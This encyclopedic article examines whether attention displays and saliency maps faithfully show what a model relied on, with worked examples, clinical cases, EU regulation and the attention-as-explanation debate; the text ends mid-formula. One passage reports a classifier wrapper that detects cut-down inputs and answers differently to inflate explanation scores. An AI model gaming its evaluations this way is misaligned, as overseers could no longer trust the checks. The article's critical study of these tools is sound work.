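# Risks of reading a model's attention as a sign of what it is considering

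## How attention displays and saliency maps are made

Attention, in machine learning, is a computation that updates a model's representation of one part of an input by mixing in information from other parts. It is the central operation of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models and many image models. Each update uses weights that add up to 1. An attention display shows these weights as colours over the input, such as the words of a patient's note or the regions of a scan. It is one kind of saliency map, which is any picture of how much each part of an input mattered to an output. Many saliency maps don't use attention. Researchers and developers have proposed both as a way for overseers, such as a doctor checking a diagnosis or a moderator checking the removal of a post, to see whether a system reached its output for acceptable reasons.

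*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation and suggested that, as a side benefit, attention "could yield more interpretable models". The evidence was a few example pictures in an appendix, in which many of the weights seemed to follow the grammar of the sentence.

### Tokens, layers and heads

A transformer splits its input into tokens. In text, a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In an image, it is a small square patch, so a 224-by-224-pixel image cut into 16-by-16-pixel patches becomes 196 tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original transformer), and adds other numbers to these to mark the token's position.

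The vectors then go through a stack of layers. BERT-base, a 2018 language model used in much of the early research on attention, has 12. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a small network then transforms each token's vector separately. Both steps add their result to the incoming vector, so the vector at the position of "fever" accumulates information from the rest of the text as it moves up the stack. A colour on "fever" in an upper layer therefore refers to a vector that also holds a good deal of information from other words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) point out in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, that this mixing complicates reading attention weights as weights on words.

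Every layer runs several attention heads side by side, each with its own learned matrices. Inside a head the model multiplies each token's vector by three of these matrices and gets three shorter vectors: the query, the key and the value. The names suggest a search, but the operation is plain arithmetic. To update token $i$, the model takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token $j$ in reach (it multiplies matching entries and adds up the products). It divides by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a key, and turns the resulting scores into weights with the softmax function:

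$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

For example, an input might have three tokens: a marker that opens the text, "the" and "fever". When one head updates "fever", the scores might be 1.95 for the first token, 0 for "the" and 0.69 for "fever" itself. Their exponentials are 7.03, 1 and 1.99, which sum to 10.02. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives attention weights of about 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20. The head's output is then 0.70 times the value vector of the first token, plus 0.10 times that of "the", plus 0.20 times that of "fever".

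Because the weights must sum to 1, a head must always put weight somewhere. Often much of it goes to the opening token or another token that carries little information, called an attention sink. The weights are also only shares in a mixture of value vectors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that a very short vector adds little to the mixture even when its weight is large.

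The model joins the outputs of all the heads, multiplies them by one more matrix and passes the result to the rest of the layer. After the last layer, the model computes its output from a single vector. This vector belongs to a special classification token in a BERT-style classifier and to the latest token in a language model, which uses it to compute probabilities for the next token.

### From weights to colours

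BERT-base has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Newer models have more, and *Gaze Heads* (2026) counts 1,152 in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both images and text. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base on Wikipedia passages averaging 122 tokens. A passage of that length produces 122 × 122 weights per head, or about 2.1 million in total. An attention display has room for only one colour per word, so whoever makes it must reduce those weights to 122 values, and the resulting picture depends on the method they use.

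The designer first chooses which token's update to show. For a classifier, the natural choice is the classification token. For a written answer, it could be the last token of the prompt, or the sum over all tokens in a generated sentence. The designer then chooses the layer and the head. Tools such as BertViz draw a separate heatmap for each head and let the viewer browse them, which works for a researcher but would be impractical for a doctor with patients waiting. Most displays therefore show one selected head or combine many.

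The three-token example shows what pooling does. Call the head worked out above head A, and suppose head B in the same layer gives weights of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80.

| What the display shows | First token | "the" | "fever" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A alone | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Head B alone | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Average of both | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Maximum of both | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Average, first token left out and the rest rescaled | – | 0.17 | 0.83 |

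The model and input are the same in every row, but a viewer would conclude from the top row that "fever" hardly counted and from the last row that it dominated.

Real models show the same sensitivity. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bits, Not Boxes*, asked Qwen3-VL-8B about objects in photographs and averaged its attention over the image. The average peaked at the top-left patch 89% of the time and fell on the object in question for 9.7% of the questions, while a patch picked at random would have hit it 19.3% of the time. They then compared the attention under each question with the attention under a generic prompt, and gave more weight to the layers where the two differed most in location. Across six models, the peak now fell on the object 72% of the time, against 22% for the plain average. (Finding the object is a different achievement from finding what the answer depended on, as Fu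 and colleagues themselves note.)

Taking the peak instead of the sum can matter as much. One second of video covers hundreds of tokens, each with little attention weight. In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) ranked the seconds of video clips by how often they contained the single most attended video token. In every layer, this ranking matched human-marked evidence no better than chance. Summing the attention over each second did modestly better, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the peak could fall anywhere in the prompt, it fell on the text of the question about 98% of the time. Other methods, such as attention rollout, combine the weights of successive layers.

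People sometimes choose which attention head to display because its patterns look sensible. *When Geometry Aligns* (2026), a study of image models, displays Head 0 throughout because its patterns were compact and corresponded clearly to regions a person would recognise. This is reasonable enough for illustrating a method, but it would be circular as a check on a model, since the head was selected for looking sensible.

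The last choice is how to map weights to colours. If the software scales them so that the largest weight gets the deepest shade, a weight of 0.02 in one display can look the same as a weight of 0.9 in another, and some word will always have the deepest shade even when the weights are nearly equal.

### Saliency maps that do not start from attention

Gradient-based methods start from the output and ask calculus how it would respond to a tiny change in the input. The plain version colours each pixel by the derivative $\partial F_c/\partial x$ of the score for class $c$. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* lists among its limits that the map does not distinguish pixels that support the class from pixels that count against it. Variants such as SmoothGrad average the map over noisy copies of the image to make it less speckled. The best-known method of the family,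 Grad-CAM, works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image and record in a "feature map" where each filter responded. Grad-CAM computes how sensitive the class score is, on average, to each feature map $A^k$ in the last such layer, uses that average as the map's weight, adds the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M = \max\Big(0, \sum_k w_k A^k\Big)$$

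Here $y_c$ is the class score and $N$ is the number of positions in a feature map. The result is a coarse grid that software enlarges to the size of the image, so the smooth glow on a scan is mostly interpolation. Gradients can also be combined with attention. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight.

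Relevance propagation also works backwards from the output, but it divides up a quantity instead of taking a derivative. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the prediction score among the units of the last layer, splits each share among the units that fed them, and continues by fixed rules until the whole score is distributed over the pixels or words. DeepLIFT, a related method, compares every unit's activity with its activity on a neutral reference input and distributes the difference. The results depend on the splitting rule in LRP and the reference input in DeepLIFT, and the viewer never sees either choice.

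Perturbation methods change the input and record how the output changes, without looking inside the model. Occlusion covers one region at a time. LIME makes many altered copies of a single input, collects the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model's coefficients set the colours on the map. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the change that a word or region makes when it joins each possible combination of the others. Twenty words have more than a million combinations, so in practice SHAP samples them. The perturbation methods that Yan and colleagues tried still needed 16 to 41 extra runs of the model per question.

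In medicine, the word "attention" often refers to saliency maps such as Grad-CAM rather than to attention weights. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 101 uses of explanation methods they found, 45 involved gradient-based methods, including 20 of Grad-CAM, and 2 involved maps of attention weights. Li, Correia and Ung (2026), in *Multi-Channel Postoperative MRI and Deep Transfer Learning to Distinguish Glioblastoma Recurrence*, call their Grad-CAM pictures "attention maps", although their convolutional network has no attention heads. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* measures "in-lung attention" from Grad-CAM, and *Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs* describes saliency maps in general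 as pictures of a model's attention. The shared word is not enough reason to apply findings about attention weights to these papers, or their findings to attention weights.

Display choices also affect these maps. *Active and Inactive Tuberculosis Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks with MLP-Mixer* multiplies its Grad-CAM maps by an outline of the lungs and blanks out pixels below a threshold. The resulting picture is cleaner, but it cannot show whether the model relies on a hospital's marker in the corner of the film.

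### Measuring influence

Influence is how much the output changes when someone alters or removes part of the input. Suppose a classifier gives a patient's note a 0.90 probability of infection, and 0.40 once the word "fever" is removed. The influence of "fever", measured by removal, is 0.50. This method can understate influence when evidence is redundant. If the note also records a temperature of 39.5 °C, deleting either item alone might change nothing, even though deleting both would sharply lower the probability.

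Removing part of an input also leaves an input unlike anything in the training data, and in some media it is impossible, because cutting a second out of a recording shifts everything after it. Yan and colleagues therefore replace the part with an empty stand-in of equal length, such as silence, black frames or blank tokens, and compare the effect with that of blanking the same number of parts at random. The gradient of the output with respect to the input takes less compute, but it describes only the effect of very small changes to the input. A model that is already nearly certain can have a gradient close to zero for a word whose deletion would change the result.

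Two scores from DeYoung and colleagues apply the same idea to a whole explanation. Let $m(x)$ be the model's probability for its predicted class on input $x$, and $r$ the set of highlighted words:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's predicted probability when the highlighted words are removed, and a higher score is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the highlighted words remain, so a lower score is better. If the probability is 0.90 for the full note, 0.40 without "fever" and 0.85 for "fever" alone, comprehensiveness is 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.05. For displays with graded colours, DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results.

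These scores are useful, but they can be manipulated. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) wrapped a classifier in a procedure that detects whether an input is whole or cut down and responds differently to each. On one dataset of medical trial reports, the comprehensiveness score of randomly chosen highlights rose from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's accuracy score stayed at 58.2.

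### Looking right and being right

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model's output depended on, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that confusing the two is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but wrong explanation. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

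Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that an explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is not. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their accuracy would improve, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be strictly faithful, and they want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for each model, task and kind of input.

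Measurements show that the highlights people find most plausible are not always the most faithful to the model. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found that attention weights agreed better than LIME with passages people had marked as evidence (0.417 against 0.280), but LIME's highlights had higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129). Li and colleagues trained networks to predict several things from brain scans. The predictions for survival and a genetic marker were no better than chance, yet the Grad-CAM maps still highlighted the tumour and its surroundings. However, the scans had been cropped around the tumour, so they contained little else to highlight.

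### Trust and reliance

How overseers feel about a system is separate from how they use its output. Reported trust is what people say, usually on a questionnaire. Overreliance means accepting an output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. Questionnaire answers are only loosely related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' reported reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between participants.

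A common definition of appropriate reliance, cited in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), is agreeing with the system when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a stricter version, which excludes luck by requiring that people can tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. If a system is right in 80 of 100 cases, a doctor who accepts every output overrelies 20 times. If a warning makes the doctor generally suspicious and they reject 20 outputs at random, they will on average reject 16 correct outputs and catch only 4 errors. A display helps with oversight if it shifts rejections to the incorrect outputs, and neither higher nor lower trust is evidence that it does.

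### From a coloured word to a considered word

Some clinical papers explicitly treat heatmaps as evidence of what a model is attending to. *A computer‐aided diagnosis (CAD) system based on convolutional neural networks*, a paper on lung cancer, says that Grad-CAM heatmaps "validate that the model is attending to anatomically and pathologically meaningful areas". A moderator makes the same inference when they see a slur highlighted and conclude that the system removed the post because of the slur.

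Inferring that a system is considering a word because the word is coloured requires several assumptions. The colour has to reflect the model's computation rather than the designer's choice of head or scale. The quantity behind the colour has to track influence, so that changing the word would change the output. The influence also has to be of the kind the overseer imagines. In a note that reads "no fever", for example, a strong colour on "fever" does not show whether the model registered the "no". Overseers also infer that a word or region without colour played no part in the output, and a doctor relies on this inference when a clean heatmap seems to rule out a shortcut.

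## The case for showing attention to the people who oversee a system

An attention display or saliency map can direct an overseer to something worth checking, such as the line in a patient's note that mentions pneumonia. It can also help explain why the system reached its output. Proposals often treat these as one benefit, but a display can be useful for checking whenever the overseer finds relevant evidence in the highlighted line, even if the system didn't use that line. It is a good explanation only if it faithfully reflects how the system reached its output, which the overseer can't determine by reading the line.

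The difference between showing what a model used and pointing to useful evidence matters most when the model relies on the wrong evidence. Suppose a model predicts pneumonia from a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray. A faithful attention map would colour the marker. A map that coloured the cloudy patch in the lung instead would help the doctor find the pneumonia, but the doctor would wrongly think that the model had used the patch.

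### Patient records and medical codes

Some early clinical proposals came from models that researchers designed around attention so that doctors could read them. *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) predicted heart failure from the diagnosis, drug and procedure codes that a health system recorded at each patient's visits. The intended reader is a clinician deciding whether a patient's risk calls for action. The model is a recurrent neural network (RNN), which processes a sequence one step at a time. It starts with the latest visit because doctors tend to do the same.

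RETAIN represents each visit as the sum of one learned vector per code. One RNN gives every visit $j$ an attention weight $\alpha_j$. A second gives it a vector $\beta_j$, with entries between −1 and 1, that strengthens, weakens or reverses each entry of the visit's vector. The model adds up the results and computes the risk from the total. Since everything after the weights is multiplication and addition, the score splits exactly into one contribution for each code at each visit (plus a constant):

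$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j \; w \cdot (\beta_j \odot e_k)\; x_{j,k}$$

Here $e_k$ is the vector of code $k$, $w$ holds the output weights, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $x_{j,k}$ is 1 if visit $j$ included code $k$ and 0 if not. Choi and colleagues plot these contributions, some of which are negative, over time. They do not plot the attention weights alone, because a weight shows which visit was influential "but not why". The average visit in their data had three codes.

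Choi and colleagues demonstrate their method on a single patient, who had skin problems for some time and then an irregular heartbeat, valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries. The skin codes contributed little to the predicted risk of 24.7%, and the heart codes contributed a lot. The risk fell to 9.0% when they reversed the order of the visits, and to 21.7% when they instead added two drugs that treat an irregular heartbeat. This is about as good as a report gets, but the formula holds $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed, while in the model both depend on the codes. Deleting a code would also change these weights, so a code's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it.

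Another clinical use is medical coding, in which hospital staff assign standard codes to a patient's discharge summary for billing and statistics. In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) trained a model called CAML to suggest codes for discharge summaries, which averaged 1,485 tokens and 16 codes each. CAML computes a separate set of attention weights over the summary for each of about 8,900 possible codes. For each code it suggests, the display shows the passage with the largest weight, and a reviewer can accept or reject the suggestion.

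To test the passages, Mullenbach and colleagues gave a physician 100 predicted codes, each with snippets from four methods, without naming the methods. The physician selected the snippets that adequately explained each code.

| How the method chose the snippet | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention weights | 46 | 22 |
| Word overlap with the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
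| Word weights in a logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| A similar network without attention | 36 | 13 |

Word overlap did about as well as attention, although it takes no account of what the model computed. The comparison slightly favors word overlap, because the researchers left out the roughly 12% of cases in which it found none. The physician was judging the snippets as pointers to relevant text. A snippet can explain why a patient's record should carry a code without having played any part in the model's prediction, so the ratings are no evidence that attention weights accurately report how the model made that prediction. Mullenbach and colleagues write that a system should be able to explain why it predicted each code, and that it is also desirable to show which parts of the text are most relevant to each code.

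One of their examples shows why the distinction is useful in practice. For the code "systolic heart failure", attention selected a passage about a leaking heart valve, which the physician did not mark as informative. The logistic regression selected a passage that mentioned "systolic dysfunction", which the physician marked as highly informative. CAML may have relied on weak evidence, which the display showed correctly, or it may have used the better passage, which the display missed. A reviewer can't tell which from the snippet, but can still read the summary to determine whether the code is right.

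*Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) makes a more modest claim about attention in a close variant of CAML. The model has over six million learned parameters, too many for anyone to follow one by one, but attention gives "some insight" by showing which regions of the text received more weight.

### Slides, X-rays and scans

Pathologists have the clearest need for a display that shows them where to look first. A digitised tissue slide often exceeds a billion pixels, and a pathologist may be looking for a small cluster of abnormal cells. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant method for handling such slides, in which software cuts the slide into patches and a model combines them into one prediction for the whole slide. In the attention-based version, the model gives each patch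 an attention weight, and the display colours the slide by these weights. The pathologist can examine the brightest areas first and then decide on the diagnosis.

These models are also attractive because developers can train them on slide-level diagnoses, without anyone outlining the tumours by hand. The attention map then gives locations that no annotator supplied. But training never checks those locations directly, so a model can classify slides correctly while giving its largest weights to tissue that merely accompanies the disease.

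Recent proposals for X-rays and scans mostly concern saliency maps that do not use attention weights. In *Artificial intelligence for dental caries diagnosis*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) review systems for detecting tooth decay in dental images. They describe Grad-CAM and a related method as ways to give dentists "intuitive rationales for alerts", which is a reporting use. The dentist has to decide whether the marked spot is decay and whether it needs treatment. Wang and colleagues do not think a heatmap is enough for this, so they ask developers to provide calibrated heatmaps, estimates of uncertainty and short written rationales, and to test all of these with a wider range of clinicians in real practices.

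### Posts and news articles

In content moderation, the usual proposal is to show a toxicity score beside the post and colour the words that raised it. A moderator then removes the post, leaves it up or passes it to a colleague. Researchers can compare a model's highlights with those in HateXplain, a 2021 dataset of social media posts in which annotators marked the words that led them to call a post hateful or offensive.

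Agreement with annotators is a sensible goal for highlights meant to point an overseer to relevant words, but a poor one for highlights meant to show what the model relied on. If a model treats the name of a minority as a sign of hate speech, accurate highlights should include the name, even though annotators would reject them. Researchers have also trained models on the HateXplain dataset to place their attention on the words annotators marked. This may make the highlights look better even if the model still relies on the name.

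Highlighting the words a system attends to saves a moderator more time when the material is long. A moderator will read all of a 20-word post anyway, so highlighting saves little time there, and most of what it could add is an explanation of why the system flagged the post. In a long article or discussion thread, being pointed to the relevant sentence saves substantial time.

Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, studied longer texts. They asked 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists to judge whether news articles were true. Highlights in one colour marked passages that bore on an article's truthfulness, and highlights in another marked emotional language. The researchers had added these by hand to stand in for an AI system's output, so the study can show how people respond to good highlights, but not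 whether attention weights would produce them.

### Five arguments for the displays

Advocates of attention displays can argue that the weights come from the model itself, unlike LIME's explanations, which come from a simpler stand-in. Eggen and colleagues call the weights a "model-internal signal with a direct interpretation". *An Explainable CNN Approach for Medical Codes Prediction from Clinical Text* (2021) likewise argues that a coding system should have explainable internal mechanics as well as explained outputs.

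The argument is strongest for a model like CAML, which has a single attention step just before the output. A passage with a weight of exactly zero for a code would add nothing to that code's score. Softmax never gives exactly zero, but Choi and colleagues mention a substitute, sparsemax, that can. A large weight is less informative, even in CAML, because the score also depends on the vector that the weight multiplies. In a transformer with many layers, information about a word with zero weight in one head can still reach the output through other heads, layers and tokens. Eggen and colleagues accept that attention weights do not directly determine a model's output.

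A second attraction is that showing attention takes little extra computation, because the model has to compute the weights anyway, while perturbation methods need many extra runs. RETAIN took 0.63 seconds to process its whole test set of about 4,900 patients, against 0.57 seconds for an ordinary RNN. The two were equally accurate, both scoring 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a logistic regression scored 0.79. RETAIN took more computation to train, typically needing about 30 passes through the data against about 10 for the ordinary RNN.

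Eggen and colleagues also use attention to save computation, replacing the many model runs needed for Shapley values with a simplified calculation based on attention weights and gradients. They note that the results describe the real model only as far as the simplified calculation resembles it. For transformers, "no extra computation" is a slight exaggeration, because much of the software that runs them computes attention in small blocks and never stores the full table of weights. A developer who wants to display the weights has to compute or save them specially.

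The third argument is that attention displays direct readers to evidence they can check. A medical coder who sees a suggested code next to the passage that supports it can compare the two without trusting the model or the display. This is the best argument for these displays, and it holds even if the attention weights don't faithfully reflect how the model reached its output. But it applies mainly to outputs that say something is present. When a system calls a scan healthy, there may be nothing to point to, and a missed tumour will be in an area the display didn't highlight. The display can also leave out a sentence that contradicts the highlighted one, such as a later note that a test had ruled out the diagnosis.

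Displays might also expose odd behaviour, which is the most important argument for safety. Borra and colleagues write that explanations let physicians detect a model's reliance on artefacts or on the peculiarities of an institution, so that it is not "right for the wrong reason". This worry is realistic. According to Wang and colleagues, systems for detecting tooth decay score between 0.76 and 0.98 in controlled studies, on the same scale as above, but routinely fall to between 0.53 and 0.57 on outside data. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to differences between clinics, including X-ray equipment that models learn as false cues.

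A heatmap could show such a cue only if the cue has a location. A marker in the corner of the film has one, but the grain of a particular sensor covers the whole image. The argument also works better for developers than for doctors. A developer who notices a highlighted marker on many films can cover it, run the model again and see whether the predictions change. The developer uses the map only to choose what to test, and learns from the second run whether the model relies on the marker. A doctor with one patient's image normally has no second run to consult, and has to take the map as evidence of what the model relied on.

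Finally, attention displays may speed up reading. Borra and colleagues describe the growing volume of imaging data as a burden that contributes to burnout among radiologists. Wang and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which AI assistance helped clinicians find their target sooner in some settings, though this finding concerns AI assistance in general, not heatmaps specifically. Readers save time mostly by spending less of it on the rest of the slide or note. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often important evidence lies outside the highlighted part and whether readers still look there.

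### What regulators ask for

Borra and colleagues also say that regulators increasingly expect explainability. The regulatory texts themselves call for transparency and human oversight but don't specify how developers should provide them.

In June 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency jointly published transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. The FDA's *CDRH Issues Guiding Principles for Transparency of Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* describes effective transparency as communicating information that could affect risks and patient outcomes. This is meant to help health workers, patients, those who pay for care and others make informed decisions. Health Canada's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* adds that the principles build on earlier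 ones from 2021, including one on the performance of the human and the AI as a team. The principles are guidance and do not oblige manufacturers to include an attention display or a saliency map.

*Article 13* of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, requires systems classed as high-risk to be transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. They must also describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable".

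*Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, "the interpretation tools and methods available". Neither article mentions attention weights, saliency maps or heatmaps. aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, an engineering guide to the Act, treats explainability techniques as a direct source of the information that Article 13 requires. That is a reasonable way to try to comply, but the articles do not prescribe it. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the Act's term for a tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A display that made people accept wrong outputs more readily would undermine that requirement.

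Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists new start dates for the high-risk rules: 2 December 2027 for systems in the fields listed in Annex III, such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Under the amending regulation, the Commission may also limit particular requirements where a product law gives equivalent protection, so the duties on a diagnostic system could still change.

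For moderation, these articles may matter less than some researchers expected. Before the Act was final, Schmitt and colleagues took it to require meaningful explanations for people who use AI to check facts. In the final text, Article 86 gives a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" to the people whom a decision affects. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that a deployer bases on a system listed in Annex III, which does not list social media moderation. The explanation must describe the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A deployer could provide that in a letter without a heatmap.

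## The case that attention does not explain decisions, and the replies

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) cites RETAIN and CAML as examples of work that presents attention as a way to interpret a model. Jain and Wallace, one of whom had presented attention this way himself, knew of no formal test of the underlying assumption that the words with large weights are responsible for the output. Their tests suggested that this assumption is mostly false. Two more papers that year shaped a debate that researchers are still having.

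### Different weights, nearly the same output

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different output. Most of their models were bidirectional LSTMs, RNNs that read a text in both directions. Such a network produces a vector for each word that can hold information from the whole text. A single attention layer combines these vectors into one, which the model uses to compute its output. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles by topic, answering questions about a passage and recognising whether a discharge summary carries the code for diabetes.

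They ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much deleting the word changed the output. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. A τ of 0.37 means that two rankings put a little over two thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with half for unrelated rankings.

| Task | LSTM: attention and gradient | LSTM: attention and deletion | Simple model: attention and gradient |
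|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes code | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Acute or chronic anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The simple model in the last column has no recurrent network, so each word's vector holds information about that word only. Its attention weights agreed better with gradients partly because Jain and Wallace held the weights fixed when they computed the gradients, which makes each word's gradient in such a model its attention weight times another factor. But the simple model's weights also agreed much better with the effect of deleting words, by about 0.375 on average, and deletion doesn't have this problem. The weaker agreement in the other models therefore seems to come from the recurrent network,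 which moves information between words before the attention layer weights them.

A low τ isn't decisive. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are no gold standard. A discharge summary of about 2,000 tokens also contains many that hardly matter, and their ranking by importance is mostly noise. Jain and Wallace reply that the same noise should lower the agreement between gradients and deletion, yet on average τ was more than 0.2 higher between those two than between either one and attention.

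For the other test, they left the trained model and its word vectors alone and replaced only the weights. Shuffling the weights at random often changed the output very little, even when one word had held most of the weight. They then searched for the most different weights $\tilde\alpha$ that would keep a classifier's output $\hat y$ within 0.01 of the original. In its simplest form, the search is:

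$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \hat\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat y(\tilde\alpha) - \hat y(\hat\alpha)| \le 0.01$$

Here $\hat\alpha$ are the original weights, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that put their weight on entirely different words. For many texts, the search found weights close to that maximum divergence. In one hostile film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" in "what a waste of time". The alternative weights highlighted "was", and the model's output was 0.01 (clearly negative) with either set.

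The diabetes task was a partial exception. When the model predicted diabetes, moving the attention weights to other words changed the output a lot. Jain and Wallace suspect this is because a few unmistakable words indicate the diagnosis. When the model predicted no diabetes, very different weights usually gave the same output. This makes sense, since no particular word in a patient's summary shows that diabetes is absent.

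### Removing the most attended sentence

Serrano and Smith (2019), working independently, gave attention an easier test to pass in *Is Attention Interpretable?*. They asked only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance to the decision, ignoring what earlier layers had done to the words. Their main model uses attention to combine words into sentences and then sentences into a document, and they tested the second step. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and reran the rest of the model. For comparison, they did the same with the weight of a randomly chosen sentence.

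Removing the sentence with the highest attention weight usually had a larger effect than removing a random one. When the random sentence mattered more, the difference was close to zero and the two weights tended to be nearly equal. So attention weights carry some information about importance. But removing the top sentence left the decision unchanged in about 86% to 91% of documents, depending on the dataset, even though the documents typically had ten sentences or fewer and the model had five or ten classes to choose from. This is probably partly because several sentences can carry the same information, as when a question about sport mentions sport more than once.

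To allow for redundancy, Serrano and Smith removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared ranking by attention with ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In each of the 16 models that mixed information between words, documents where the gradient ranking changed the decision sooner outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models that applied attention to whole texts after a recurrent network, they often had to remove a large share of the words before the decision changed. In models that did not mix information between words, far fewer removals were enough, and attention did about as well as gradients or better.

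### Four tests in reply

The best-known reply is *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019). Wiegreffe had co-written the CAML paper. Both found the weak correlations convincing but objected to the swapped weights. A model learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so weights set by hand do not come from any trained model. The search for swapped weights also had a lot of freedom, because it could adjust 179 weights for an average film review and had to preserve only one output. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests instead.

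Wiegreffe and Pinter began by forcing a model to weight all words equally. This barely changed the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and is 1 at best, on the two news tasks. It fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. On the diabetes task, it fell more, from 0.775 to 0.706. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both news tasks because attention can't explain a result that doesn't need it. That is a fair reason to drop a dataset, but it also matters to anyone reading heatmaps, because one from these models could look just as convincing as any other.

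The next test was to train eight models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting parameters, to see how much attention varies when nobody is trying to change it. Attention varied little on sentences from film reviews, but it varied so much for patients without diabetes that Jain and Wallace's alternatives looked less remarkable. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) also found very unstable attention on the diabetes data. This instability weakens Jain and Wallace's argument, but it is also a problem for doctors, who could see different words highlighted for the same patient after a routine retraining.

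Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained whole models to imitate the original's outputs while using different attention. For an alternative model $a$ and original $b$, training minimised

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

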